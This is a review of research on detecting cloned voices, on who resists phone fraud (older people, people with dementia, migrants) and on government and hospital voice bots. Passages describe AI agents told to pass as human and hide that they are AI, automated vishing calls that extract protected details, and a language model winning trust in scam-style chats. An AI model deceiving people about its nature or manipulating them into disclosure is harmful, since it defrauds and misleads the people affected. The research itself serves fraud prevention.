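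The results probably differ partly because of who took part. Barrington and colleagues' listeners had an average age of 35, so few can have been over 60, and the ages that Müller and Choong plot stop at 49. The voices may matter too. Younger people could still hear something odd in WaveNet, which gave them an advantage over older listeners. If current clones fool most listeners of any age, that gap will close because younger people have got worse at recognising synthetic voices. An experiment with many people over 70 and up-to-date voices would settle this, but none of these studies comes close to that.

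### Hearing

A cochlear implant is an electronic device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly. It restores enough hearing for many deaf people to use a phone, but it conveys pitch and intonation poorly, so someone with an implant may struggle to tell a question from a statement, or anger from fear.

Pasternak, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Impact of Audio Deepfakes in the Presence of Cochlear Implant*, asked 35 implant users and 87 hearing people to judge twenty clips each. Half the clips were genuine. The rest came from two text-to-speech systems and three voice-conversion systems, which keep a real speaker's delivery. The paper's results section gives the share of fakes that each group took for real people:

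| Type of fake | Hearing listeners | Implant users |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | 13.7% | 24.8% |
| Voice conversion | 41.2% | 52% |

The paper's summary differs from these figures. It describes implant users as similar to hearing people on text-to-speech, though they made nearly twice as many errors. It also gives their accuracy on voice conversion as 67 percent, which looks like their overall accuracy (67.6 percent, against 78.1 percent for hearing listeners). The figures in the table are more trustworthy because they roughly agree with the rest of the results. Weighted by the mix of clips, they imply that implant users caught 59 percent of all fakes, close to the 57 percent that the paper reports separately.

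Voice conversion was the harder kind of synthetic speech for both groups to detect. The implant users still heard some difference, since they suspected about half of the converted voices but only about a fifth of the genuine ones. Pasternak and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing some of these users' results as worse than random guessing. The implant users' d′ for voice conversion is roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which of the paper's figures for genuine clips one uses. Barrington and colleagues' listeners scored about the same with ElevenLabs clones.

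Among listeners who said they judged converted voices by pitch, hearing listeners were right 56.5 percent of the time and implant users 29.2 percent. Breathing misled almost everyone, because voice conversion keeps the breathing of the person actually speaking. Implant users who relied on a robotic sound were right more than 96 percent of the time, but current systems seldom sound robotic.

In a fraud, then, implant users are at the greatest disadvantage when a live criminal cries and improvises through a cloned voice. They would do better against a machine reading out text, at least if it used the kind of synthetic speech in this experiment, which came from a 2019 collection. Most of the clips lasted less than two seconds, and the researchers could not compare types of device because they tested only 35 implant users.

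Far more people wear hearing aids than have implants, but the experiments mostly leave them out. Herrmann excluded hearing-aid users, and Warren and colleagues excluded anyone who reported hearing difficulty. This evidence therefore doesn't show how well an 80-year-old with a hearing aid and a landline would recognise a synthetic voice, although many grandparents fit that description.

Blind people also depend heavily on the phone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two studies of blind and low-vision listeners, whose accuracy was roughly 50 to 60 percent, only slightly above guessing. In five of the ten other studies in the review, accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent. This doesn't show that blindness caused the lower accuracy, because the clips differed between studies, and in one of the two studies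 of blind and low-vision listeners, the researchers played them through video-conferencing software that may have distorted the sound.

The same review covers distraction, which matters to anyone who answers the phone while doing something else. In their own experiment, Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge cloned newsreaders while doing a light memory task, which did not generally make them less accurate. Showing related video footage improved their accuracy. A light memory task is very different from hearing that one's daughter has been arrested, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people recognise cloned voices when they panic.

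### Language

In Cooke and colleagues' survey, people were only slightly worse at judging whether a voice was synthetic when it spoke a foreign language. They were right about 55.3 percent of audio clips in languages they spoke fluently and 52.3 percent in foreign ones. The difference is statistically reliable given the survey's sample size, but both figures are close to guessing.

Evidence is mixed on whether native speakers recognise synthetic voices better than non-native speakers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that native listeners had an advantage in the 2021 version of the online game. Müller and Choong found no significant difference in the 2026 version. The game was in English and people chose to play it, so the non-native players were probably comfortable in English. Their results may not apply to a recent immigrant who has to concentrate to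 follow a call from the tax office. Herrmann, Warren and colleagues, and Pasternak and colleagues did not test such listeners, because they recruited only people whose first language was English.

Mai and colleagues found synthetic Mandarin no easier or harder to detect than synthetic English. This finding doesn't show how well people detect synthetic speech in a language they know poorly.

Although these experiments do not test it, someone with limited English may attribute an odd rhythm or a strange choice of words to their own gaps in the language. They may also rely more on other signs that a call is genuine, such as a caller who speaks their mother tongue. That sign has lost much of its value because voice software now works in many languages.

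### How long does it take in a live conversation?

A call gives the listener more to go on than a clip. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 people in video calls with AI agents whose instructions were to present themselves as human and avoid disclosing that they were AI. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would meet a machine. The two sides spoke for about 13 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants said how long it had taken them to realise:

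| Time until they realised | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| More than 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never | 1.0% |

This result looks far more hopeful than those of the clip experiments, but much of it depends on seeing the agents. The clue participants mentioned most often was unnatural movement, and facial expression came third, but neither is available on a phone call. Tone of voice came second, yet participants also rated the sound as the most realistic part of the agents. They also noticed the delay before the agents replied, which averaged 3.8 seconds, but faster systems will remove some of that clue.

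Respondents also gave these timings from memory, and the question itself revealed that the other party had been an AI. Few people like to admit that they talked to a machine for ten minutes without noticing, so some of the "within 10 seconds" answers may understate how long it took. Even if the answers are accurate, recognition within ten seconds may come too late in a family-emergency call. Taking half a minute to recognise a service bot does little harm, but a cloned relative may speak for only a few seconds before a human "lawyer" takes over.

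### People whom the experiments leave out

None of the experiments above set out to test people with dementia, people with an intellectual disability, or children. The studies that recruited participants took only adults, and Herrmann, who was studying normal ageing, excluded anyone with a history of neurological disease. His finding about emotion gives reason to expect that people whose condition makes tone of voice hard to read would have trouble recognising synthetic voices, but none of these studies tested this. The standard method is also a practical obstacle, because it asks people to remember an instruction, listen to dozens of clips and give a considered answer to each, and someone who cannot do that may still be able to answer the phone.

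No published experiment appears to have tested whether listeners can recognise a clone of their own relative's voice. This is the other large gap in the research, and the most awkward one, because these are the calls that frighten families. Almost all the voices in the studies belonged to strangers, and listeners had at best a few seconds of the original to compare with the clone.

A mother has decades of her daughter's voice to compare with, which should help her, and Lavan and colleagues suggest that clones may be less convincing to people who know the speaker. But in the most relevant experiment, described by Gohsen and colleagues, researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and only 37 percent of answers correctly identified the clone. Participants could also answer "no idea", so, as with the scam scripts, that figure is not directly comparable with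 50 percent, but it does show that knowing a voice from lectures offers limited protection.

Knowing the speaker could even make a cloned voice harder to detect, because people expect a relative to sound different when crying, ill or calling on a bad line, and they fill in the rest from memory. To test this, researchers would have to clone a family member's voice with everyone's consent and play a clip of it, ideally sobbing, over the phone to parents and grandparents who do not know which calls are real. They would also have to avoid frightening the listeners badly, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a test.

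## Who is least able to resist a persuasive caller?

A listener who notices that a voice is fake still has to hang up, refuse, or insist on calling back while the caller presses for an answer. People can also refuse a caller they believe. A father convinced that his son is in jail, for example, may still send no money because he never hands cash to couriers. In the formula for expected loss, resistance covers both $a$, the chance of complying with a voice one believes, and $b$, the chance of complying with a voice one doubts.

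### Doubting a caller and obeying anyway

Experiments on fraud calls suggest that $b$ can be large. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) ("vishing" is voice phishing, or fraud by phone call), 240 people recruited online played a secretary at an invented company. An automated caller tried to get one protected detail from each of them: the chief executive's direct number, a password or the secretary's Social Security number, all made up for the experiment. It succeeded with 124 people. The researchers then revealed that the callers had been AI and asked when participants had noticed. About 82 percent, or 197 people, said at once or after a few exchanges. Even if everyone who failed to notice gave the detail away, the overlap is at least

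$$197 + 124 - 240 = 81$$

So at least 81 people, or at least 41 percent of those who noticed they were talking to a machine, complied anyway. Some may have said later that they noticed sooner than they did. Noticing a machine also doesn't mean noticing a fraud, since honest companies use voice agents too, and the data the participants were protecting was made up. But one participant, who worked for an IT company, wrote that they had given out the chief executive's number in the experiment, though their employer never does.

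People who found the voice more realistic disclosed information slightly more often (a correlation of about 0.2). The voices and language models date from 2024, and some participants complained of delays and interruptions, so fewer people would probably recognize a current system as AI so quickly.

Of the 116 people who kept the detail back, 48 put the caller off without saying no, for instance by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help. More specific instructions helped people resist. When the researchers asked participants only to be professional, 46 of 60 gave the detail away. A general reminder not to share confidential information brought this down to 35 in another group of 60, and a list of the details to protect brought it down to 23. A video saying that the company had already suffered such attacks made little further difference (20). An employee can also refuse by saying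 "I'm not authorised to do that", an excuse that isn't available to a grandmother spending her own savings.

In 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues called the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff and faculty, who did not know they were in an experiment (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). Recorded messages asked for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. In response, 148 people (4.9 percent) pressed keys, but the system did not record which ones.

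After a recording explained the experiment, 37 of the 148 said that the message had not convinced them. A few said they had entered false digits. Others may have complied despite real doubts, and some probably did not want to admit that they had been fooled. Tu and colleagues left out all 37 and estimated that the calls had possibly tricked 111 people, or 3.7 percent of all those they called. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been considerably higher.

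### The story counts for more than the voice

Tu and colleagues tested ten versions of the call on 300 phones each, with success rates from 0.3 to 10.3 percent. The most successful version used a synthesised voice from 2017 to tell people that the university was about to withhold their pay, and the phone displayed the name "W-2 Administration", after an American tax form. When only the voice was changed, from synthetic to a recorded human, the number of people possibly tricked went from 2 to 6 in 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

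The organization the caller claimed to represent made a far larger difference. Messages claiming to be from the university possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, and those claiming to be from the IRS, the US tax agency, only 3 of 600. Most people who explained why they had doubted the tax calls said that the IRS does not make calls like that. They knew about that fraud, but that knowledge did not carry over to a message about their pay.

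The paper's abstract attributes the effect to spoofed caller ID, but its tests support this less strongly. Displaying the department's name raised the number of people possibly tricked from 21 to 31 in 300, a difference that could again be due to chance. In the IRS version, a toll-free number did work better than a Washington one (12 against 2 in 300). Threats worked about as well as promises of money (23 and 19 people in 600), though a recorded warning about a lawsuit is mild compared with a call from a sobbing relative.

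*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey experiment, in which 4,100 US adults heard or read scam calls, some in AI voices and some in human ones. Overall, 16.5 percent said they would or might comply, but the figure reached 36 percent for the scenario with a relative in distress. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human callers.

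The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people took the caller for a machine. That fits the other experiments, although it is partly circular, because people who intend to comply will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. The answers are also people's predictions of their own behaviour. Someone calmly answering a survey may overestimate how firmly they would refuse, and someone who answers "unsure" might well call a relative before paying anything.

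*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to a real family-emergency call. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it to call the other from what looked like that person's number. The people who took the calls found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, and both sides thought it would work best in a family emergency. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that a familiar voice and a trusted number reinforce each other.

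### A fake pension agency rings 644 older people

The best evidence on how well older people resist fraud comes from a simulated scam in the Chicago area. Rush University Medical Center ran it with the education foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in late 2021, the researchers approached 644 members of a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was 85.6, and the oldest was 104. They had agreed to yearly assessments of their memory and health but did not know about the simulated scam.

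The researchers invented an agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. In its name, they sent everyone two letters, emailed the 223 people whose email addresses they had, and had a human agent phone everyone up to twice. The agent told people about unusual activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked them to confirm whether the activity was theirs. The letters also gave a number to call.

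Yu and colleagues sorted people into three groups:

- 441 people (68.5 percent) neither answered the calls nor rang the number.
- 97 people (15.1 percent) spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave nothing away. Asking what the task force was counted as scepticism.
- 106 people (16.4 percent) spoke to the agent without scepticism or gave information.

The 441 people in the largest group avoided the fraud because the caller never reached them, which shows low exposure but not necessarily strong resistance. The second round of calls reached 61 people whom the first had missed, and a gang that kept ringing would have reached more. Resistance can be measured only among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, and 52 percent of them ended up in the last group. The overall figure of 16.4 percent is close to Heiding and colleagues' 16.5 percent by coincidence, since one measures what people did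 when called and the other what they thought they might do.

About half of those who answered the phone ended up in the last group (94 of 186), as did 12 of the 17 who rang the number themselves. Seventeen people are too few to establish a difference, but one would be expected, because those who rang had already believed the letter enough to do so. Hanging up and calling back protects people only if they get the number from a source other than the caller.

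Not everyone in the last group would have lost money, since some had only confirmed that they had not changed their account or address. But nearly three-quarters of that group gave personal information. Close to 5 percent of all participants, or roughly 30 people, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which is about 15 percent of those who spoke to the agent. A real gang would probably do better, because it would name a real agency and apply pressure, and Yu and colleagues' agent did neither. The participants were also 92 percent White and averaged 16 years of education, so the results may not apply to other older Americans. The caller was human, so the experiment does not show whether a voice agent would do better or worse.

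Scam awareness, measured by questionnaire, was the most consistent difference between people who yielded and people who did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means less aware, those who yielded averaged 2.55 and the sceptics 2.25, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Those who yielded were still the least aware when Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia. Sceptics also answered more financial literacy questions correctly (80 percent against 73 percent) and had the highest cognitive scores, but these differences were no longer statistically reliable without the participants who had dementia.

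Dementia affected two parts of the risk in opposite directions, which the paper's group totals make it possible to work out:

| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke to the agent | 19 of 82 (23%) | 184 of 562 (33%) |
| Yielded, among those who spoke | 15 of 19 (79%) | 91 of 184 (49%) |
| Yielded, among everyone | 15 of 82 (18%) | 91 of 562 (16%) |

People with dementia were less likely to speak to the agent but much more likely to yield if they did, so among everyone the agent tried to reach, people with and without dementia yielded at nearly the same rate. Of the 19 people with dementia who spoke to the agent, 15 (79 percent) yielded. That is a small sample, but it suggests that anything that makes someone with dementia easier to reach by phone, such as a simpler handset or a mobile they always carry, also raises their risk of fraud unless something screens the calls.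 Protecting only people with a diagnosis would also be a mistake, because 91 of the 106 people who yielded did not have dementia.

### Memory and mild decline

The evidence on milder cognitive decline is mixed, largely because researchers have measured different things. In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) interviewed 50 older people in Japan with cognitive decline, ranging from mild impairment to mild dementia, and 51 without. Participants rated how well six statements described them, for example that they would be frightened if a stranger spoke to them in a strong tone, or happy if someone praised them. None of them received a sham call.

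The two groups scored almost the same, 4.9 and 4.6 out of 18. Surprisingly, within the group with decline, people with better general cognition rated themselves as more vulnerable. Ueno and colleagues conclude that mild decline raises the risk, whereas people with more severe decline may not understand the fraud well enough to fall for it.

The title overstates the result, since people with decline scored no higher for vulnerability than people without it. A simpler explanation for the pattern within the group is that dementia often reduces people's insight into their own difficulties, and someone who no longer notices how easily a stranger frightens them will give themselves a low score. Ueno and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Han and colleagues that found the opposite among people with mild impairment, where lower cognition went with higher vulnerability.

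The Chicago results fit part of the Japanese explanation, that people with dementia may escape some frauds because they do not answer or cannot follow what the caller wants. But 15 of 19 yielded, so this gives little protection once a conversation is under way. A patient caller could remove much of the remaining protection by repeating each instruction, and a voice agent can do this for as long as the call lasts.

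Memory also matters in people without any diagnosis. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 healthy adults aged 18 to 90 on phishing, which uses messages that imitate a trusted sender to get information. Over 30 days, the researchers secretly sent each person 60 fake phishing emails and recorded whether they opened any, clicked a link or submitted information. Participants also rated how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of which were genuine.

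Older people did worse on both tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for education, income and computer literacy. Among the 46 people who carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, those who were older and had poorer working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds) did worst. The researchers found no such pattern among the other 136.

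The evidence for a link with age is stronger than for a link with genes. Of the seven cognitive abilities that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested, only working memory stood out, and its result was barely statistically significant in each task. The same people took both tasks, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. The two measures were also only weakly correlated (0.21 in absolute value), so how well a person spots a suspicious email in a test is a poor guide to what they do with one at home.

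Working memory may well matter more on the phone than in email, but this experiment did not test that. Someone reading an email can reread it, leave it until the evening or show it to someone. On the phone, the caller sets the pace, and the listener has to remember what the "lawyer" said a minute ago, compare it with what the "grandson" said, and answer at the same time.

### Loneliness, and having somebody to ask

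The evidence that loneliness makes people more vulnerable to fraud is mixed, although loneliness appears on most lists of risk factors. In Chicago, the people who yielded were no lonelier, more depressed or more trusting than the sceptics, and their social networks were about the same size. Ueno and colleagues found no link between their vulnerability scale and loneliness, social support or living with family. Among the earlier studies they review, Alves and Wilson found that older victims of telemarketing fraud were more often divorced or separated, while Van Wyk and Mason found more victims among people with active social lives. It is also hard to tell cause from effect in surveys of victims, because fraud can break up families and leave people lonely.

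Loneliness seems more likely to matter in frauds that build a relationship over weeks than in a single short call from an imaginary agency. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 36 volunteers chatted by text with two strangers, one a human and the other a language model, without knowing that either was a machine. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*, in what appears to be the same experiment, 46 percent agreed to install an app after a week when the AI suggested it, and 18 percent when the human did. With at most 36 people, that is a difference of ten people or fewer. The result shows that software can earn trust over time, but the volunteers came from a university community, used text and were not selected for loneliness, so it does not show that lonely people are easier to win over.

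Being isolated is different from feeling lonely. A widow with many friends may not feel lonely but still have nobody in the house when the phone rings, while a married man who feels lonely may have a wife who asks who is calling. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over and found that they often relied on people they trusted to help them detect scams.

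*The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* (Lam, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 142 people aged 55 or over in Hong Kong, who turned to friends with better digital skills. The study uses a criminological theory that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. Daily phone habits and a sense of duty to relatives made people suitable targets. The most common frauds in the study included impersonations of close relatives and "guess who I am" calls, in which the victim typically suggests a name and the caller adopts it. Someone who feels obliged to help a nephew and is embarrassed at not knowing his voice can be deceived without any voice cloning.

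A fraudster's demand for secrecy removes the guardian, but these studies do not measure how much a second opinion reduces losses.

### Migrants and people who speak the language poorly

The experiments on compliance provide little direct evidence about people who struggle with the caller's language. The automated-call experiment of 2024 was limited to people whose primary language was English, and Lam and colleagues recruited only Cantonese speakers. Neither Tu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared people by language. The discussion below is therefore inferred from how people in these experiments resisted.

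Much of the resistance consisted of asking what the agency was, questioning the caller's purpose, citing a policy or steering the caller to a colleague. All of these are harder for people who speak the language badly, particularly when the caller talks fast and sounds official. Someone who often misunderstands officials may also go along with a strange request to be polite.

Knowing how institutions behave also helps people resist. The university staff who rejected the tax calls knew that the IRS does not make such calls. A recent immigrant may not know how the tax office, police or immigration service normally contacts people, and may come from a country where officials do demand payment on the spot. A threat of deportation frightens a person on a temporary visa more than a threat of a fine, and calling the real authority to check may seem dangerous.

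Poor command of the caller's language can also protect people, as Ueno and colleagues suggest severe cognitive decline does, because a caller cannot easily defraud someone who does not understand the request. Multilingual voice software weakens this protection. A gang that once needed a Vietnamese or Tigrinya speaker can now use a voice agent instead, if the software supports the language. How many people this would affect depends on how well they resist persuasion in their own language, and limited English is no reason to expect them to do worse than anyone else.

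### Are older people easier to defraud?

The claim has some support. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that earlier field experiments, which also sent people fake phishing emails without telling them, consistently found that susceptibility rose with age. Every participant in their own experiment got the same number of emails, so the age difference cannot come from criminals sending more to older people.

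Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in a review that Ueno and colleagues cite, found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud disproportionately affects older adults. Laboratory tests of phishing have also given mixed results. In one, older people classified emails more accurately than younger people, and in another, younger adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. The 2024 automated-call experiment found no significant effect of age, with a slight tendency for older participants to give away less, but the average participant was 37 and the oldest was 68. In Chicago, age made no difference to who yielded, but nearly everyone there was over 65. None of these experiments put the same call to people of 30 and people of 85, which is the comparison needed to test whether older people are less able to resist.

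Records of victims cannot replace that comparison, because a group that resists as well as any other can still make up most of the victims if it takes most of the calls. In Japan, older people were the victims in 83.7 percent of the fraud cases reported in 2019, according to Ueno and colleagues, but this count does not measure how many calls each age group received. Men rated themselves as more vulnerable in the Japanese interviews, yet women made up 65.3 percent of the country's fraud victims over 65. Ueno and colleagues suggest that older Japanese women are more often at home during the day and answer the phone. There are also more older women than older men, because women live longer.

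Targeting probably explains much of the age pattern in phone fraud. A gang that impersonates grandchildren calls people old enough to have them, so the average victim age of 84 in the Massachusetts case mainly reflects whom the gang chose to call. Wealth explains part of the gap in losses, since older Americans report larger losses per complaint to the FBI but do not file more complaints per person than people in their forties.

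Average loss depends on more than wealth. Victims who do not realise what has happened can pay again, so poor memory could raise the loss per victim without raising the number of victims. Urgency makes callers harder to resist at any age, but how much harder is unknown because experimenters cannot ethically frighten people as a criminal would.

On this evidence, age alone is a poor guide to who will resist a call. Resistance does fall with age in some people, most clearly those with dementia, and it fell more generally in the email experiments. But about half of the people without dementia who spoke to the agent in Chicago yielded, as did about half of the much younger group in the automated-call experiment. The tasks differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but neither gives much reason to expect younger people to resist.

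Automation could also change whom criminals call. Heiding and colleagues calculate that fraud calls by human operators lose money at US wages, while calls by several AI models already appear profitable. When each call takes a human caller's time, it makes sense to concentrate on people with savings and a landline. Cheap automated calls make it worthwhile to also call people with less to lose, including young people and recent immigrants, who look relatively safe in current loss figures.

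## Do legitimate service bots help or harm people who struggle on the phone?

A hospital that can't pay nurses to ring 2,000 people about a screening test can have software ring them in a week, and an agency that has lost thousands of staff can have software answer its main number. So far, service bots seem to help most when they call people who would otherwise have heard nothing, speak their language and make one simple offer. They do the most harm when someone with an unusual problem has to get past a bot to reach the only people who can solve it.

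### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 74 million people, most of them old or disabled. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, more than a third of recipients in one survey said they could not afford necessities such as food or housing without the money. A phone call that goes wrong can therefore seriously harm them.

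In April 2025, the agency put a voice agent on its national phone number. It asks callers how it can help and tries to match their answers to one of 74 common questions. Other automated services on the line can confirm someone's benefits, order a replacement Medicare card or check on a claim. These are generally available at any hour, while staff answer only on weekdays. A caller who wants a person can say "agent". If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call back.

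The number of people the automation serves is uncertain. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), from the agency's Office of the Inspector General, reports that it served almost 2.9 million calls a month in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before. But until April 2025, the agency counted the system's responses rather than calls, so a caller who asked three questions could count three times. Figures the agency later sent to Senator Collins also suggest that the earlier counts were too high. They show 24.7 million self-service callers from October 2024 to April 2025, but 13.2 million in the same months a year later.

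Callers probably did not abandon the automation in such numbers, so the new way of counting is the likelier explanation. The auditors vouched for the automation count only from May 2025 onwards. Their total of 68 million callers served in the year, up 65 percent, appears to include the earlier months too, which would make the true rise smaller.

### What the waiting time leaves out

The agency's main measure of its phone service is the average speed of answer, meaning the time callers spend on hold before they reach an employee. Anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. The auditors also published the two waits that this average hides:

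| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Wait of callers who stayed on hold | 51 min | 1 h 40 min | 19 min |
| Wait for a callback | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |

The zeros outweigh everything else, because 23.8 million callers received a callback that year and only 9.3 million held until someone answered. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives yearly averages of 59 minutes on hold and 111 minutes for a callback. Counting callbacks as zero, and then at their real length, gives:

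$$\frac{9.3 \times 59 + 23.8 \times 0}{33.1} \approx 17 \text{ minutes} \qquad \frac{9.3 \times 59 + 23.8 \times 111}{33.1} \approx 96 \text{ minutes}$$

The first result is close to the 15.9 minutes the agency reported. The second is roughly how long callers who got through waited to speak to a person.

The auditors found the agency's figures accurate, as the agency announced in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Most people would rather wait for a callback than sit on hold, but callbacks suit some callers badly. The system tries three times, and the agency cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day. Someone who doesn't hear the phone, or has forgotten asking for the call, has to start again.

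About 25 million calls in the year ended without service, and the average excludes them. They include callers who gave up on hold, typically after 22 to 38 minutes, and people who heard a message telling them to try later. In June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office made more than 50 test calls. More than half never reached a human, and the average wait for the rest was 102 minutes. The test was small and run by a political opponent of the agency's leadership, but the auditors found that callers who stayed on hold that month waited an average of 64.5 minutes. The published average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes.

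Waits have since become shorter. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, with automation handling 40 percent of calls. For July 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes, down 98 percent from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. The 34 minutes appears to cover only the first seven months of fiscal 2024, since the full-year average was 28. Still, according to the letter to Senator Collins, 75 percent of calls were answered from October to April, up from 48 percent a year earlier. The other 25 percent, about 12 million calls, reached neither a person nor an automated answer.

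The bot may account for only part of the improvement. From July 2025, the agency moved about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the national line, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes within a month. Staff on that line served 22.9 million callers from October 2025 to April 2026, up from 17.5 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of people staff served on the local offices' own lines fell from 15.3 to 11.8 million, while self-service there rose from 1.4 to 5.7 million. People who call a local office to avoid the national bot are now more likely to reach an automated system there too.

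### Callers who could not get past the bot

John McGing called the agency on behalf of his son to ask about preventing overpayments, which it can later reclaim. KFF Health News reports that the bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions and that pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the software apparently malfunctioned. McGing had worked for the agency, so he knew what to ask and how to phrase it.

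*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls that AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, made to the Social Security phone bot. AARP calls the test unscientific. The bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that one client asked about appealing an overpayment and was told about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. With other clients, the bot treated their questions as answered and hung up. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

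Many of Dama's clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need someone to help them work out what they are trying to ask. Software that matches a question to a list of 74 cannot easily do that. A good human clerk hears "they've stopped my money" and asks whether the caller has moved, changed banks or had a letter. KFF Health News reports that the previous administration had tested a similar bot but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, said her team first wanted to clean up the policy information the bot relied on.

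None of this shows how often the bot fails, and the agency's statistics can't show it either. Only callers who speak to an employee can take its survey, and 87 percent of those who took it in fiscal 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency also collects comments on a website, but people who struggle on the phone may well struggle there too. Nextgov reports that nearly 4 million people hung up on the automated system before getting help between May and September 2025. It puts this at 2 percent of all callers, which must be too low, because its other figures imply about 85 million calls in the whole year, and 4 million is nearly 5 percent of that. The share of calls in those five months is higher still.

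Even this number leaves out people who gave up after an irrelevant answer, and these people can look the same in a call log as those who got what they wanted.

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to change her bank details. AARP reports that she repeatedly rang both the local office and the national line without reaching anyone, and that the callback she requested never came. The website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her old account was closed, her payments had stopped, and the nearest office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually resolved the problem. The bot was only one of several obstacles in her case, but automation is much riskier when the other ways to get help have also failed.

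Reaching a person doesn't guarantee an answer. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates of 187 lawyers and advocates who often deal with the agency. More than 70 percent said they typically could not resolve a client's problem in two contacts, and 120 said clients had trouble receiving the agency's calls at the appointed time. Many blamed the agency for routing calls to offices that could not act on the case. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the left-leaning research group CBPP, adds that many reassigned staff have only a few hours of training for the phones. These complaints come from advocates who handle difficult cases, so they overstate the trouble for an ordinary caller, but a list of common questions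 does not cover those difficult cases.

### Bots that ring patients

Outgoing calls look better, partly because the organisation chooses a task that software can manage.

*Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of calls made in September 2024 by a voice agent named Ana. Ana rang 1,878 patients of WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, who were due for bowel-cancer screening and did not use the group's website. It explained a home test that looks for blood in the stool, answered questions and offered to send a kit. It spoke English or Spanish, settling on the language at the start of each call.

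| | Spanish speakers (517) | English speakers (1,361) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that connected | 69.6% | 53.0% |
| Accepted a kit, among everyone called | 18.2% (94) | 7.1% (97) |
| Accepted a kit, among those reached | about 26% | about 13% |
| Average length of call | 6.05 min | 4.03 min |

The third row, calculated from the first two, shows that Spanish speakers were twice as likely to accept even once the call had connected. Bhimani and colleagues also found that their odds of accepting were twice as high after adjusting for age, sex, state and length of call. Adjusting for length of call is questionable, because agreeing to a kit presumably makes the call longer.

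This result is encouraging because Spanish-speaking Americans have lower screening rates. But it does not show that the bot worked better than a bilingual nurse or a letter in Spanish would have, because Bhimani and colleagues compared two groups of patients who all received the same kind of call. If Spanish speakers have had fewer offers in their own language, more of them may also have been ready to say yes to anyone who asked. The researchers did not know how many people used the kit. Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes Ana.

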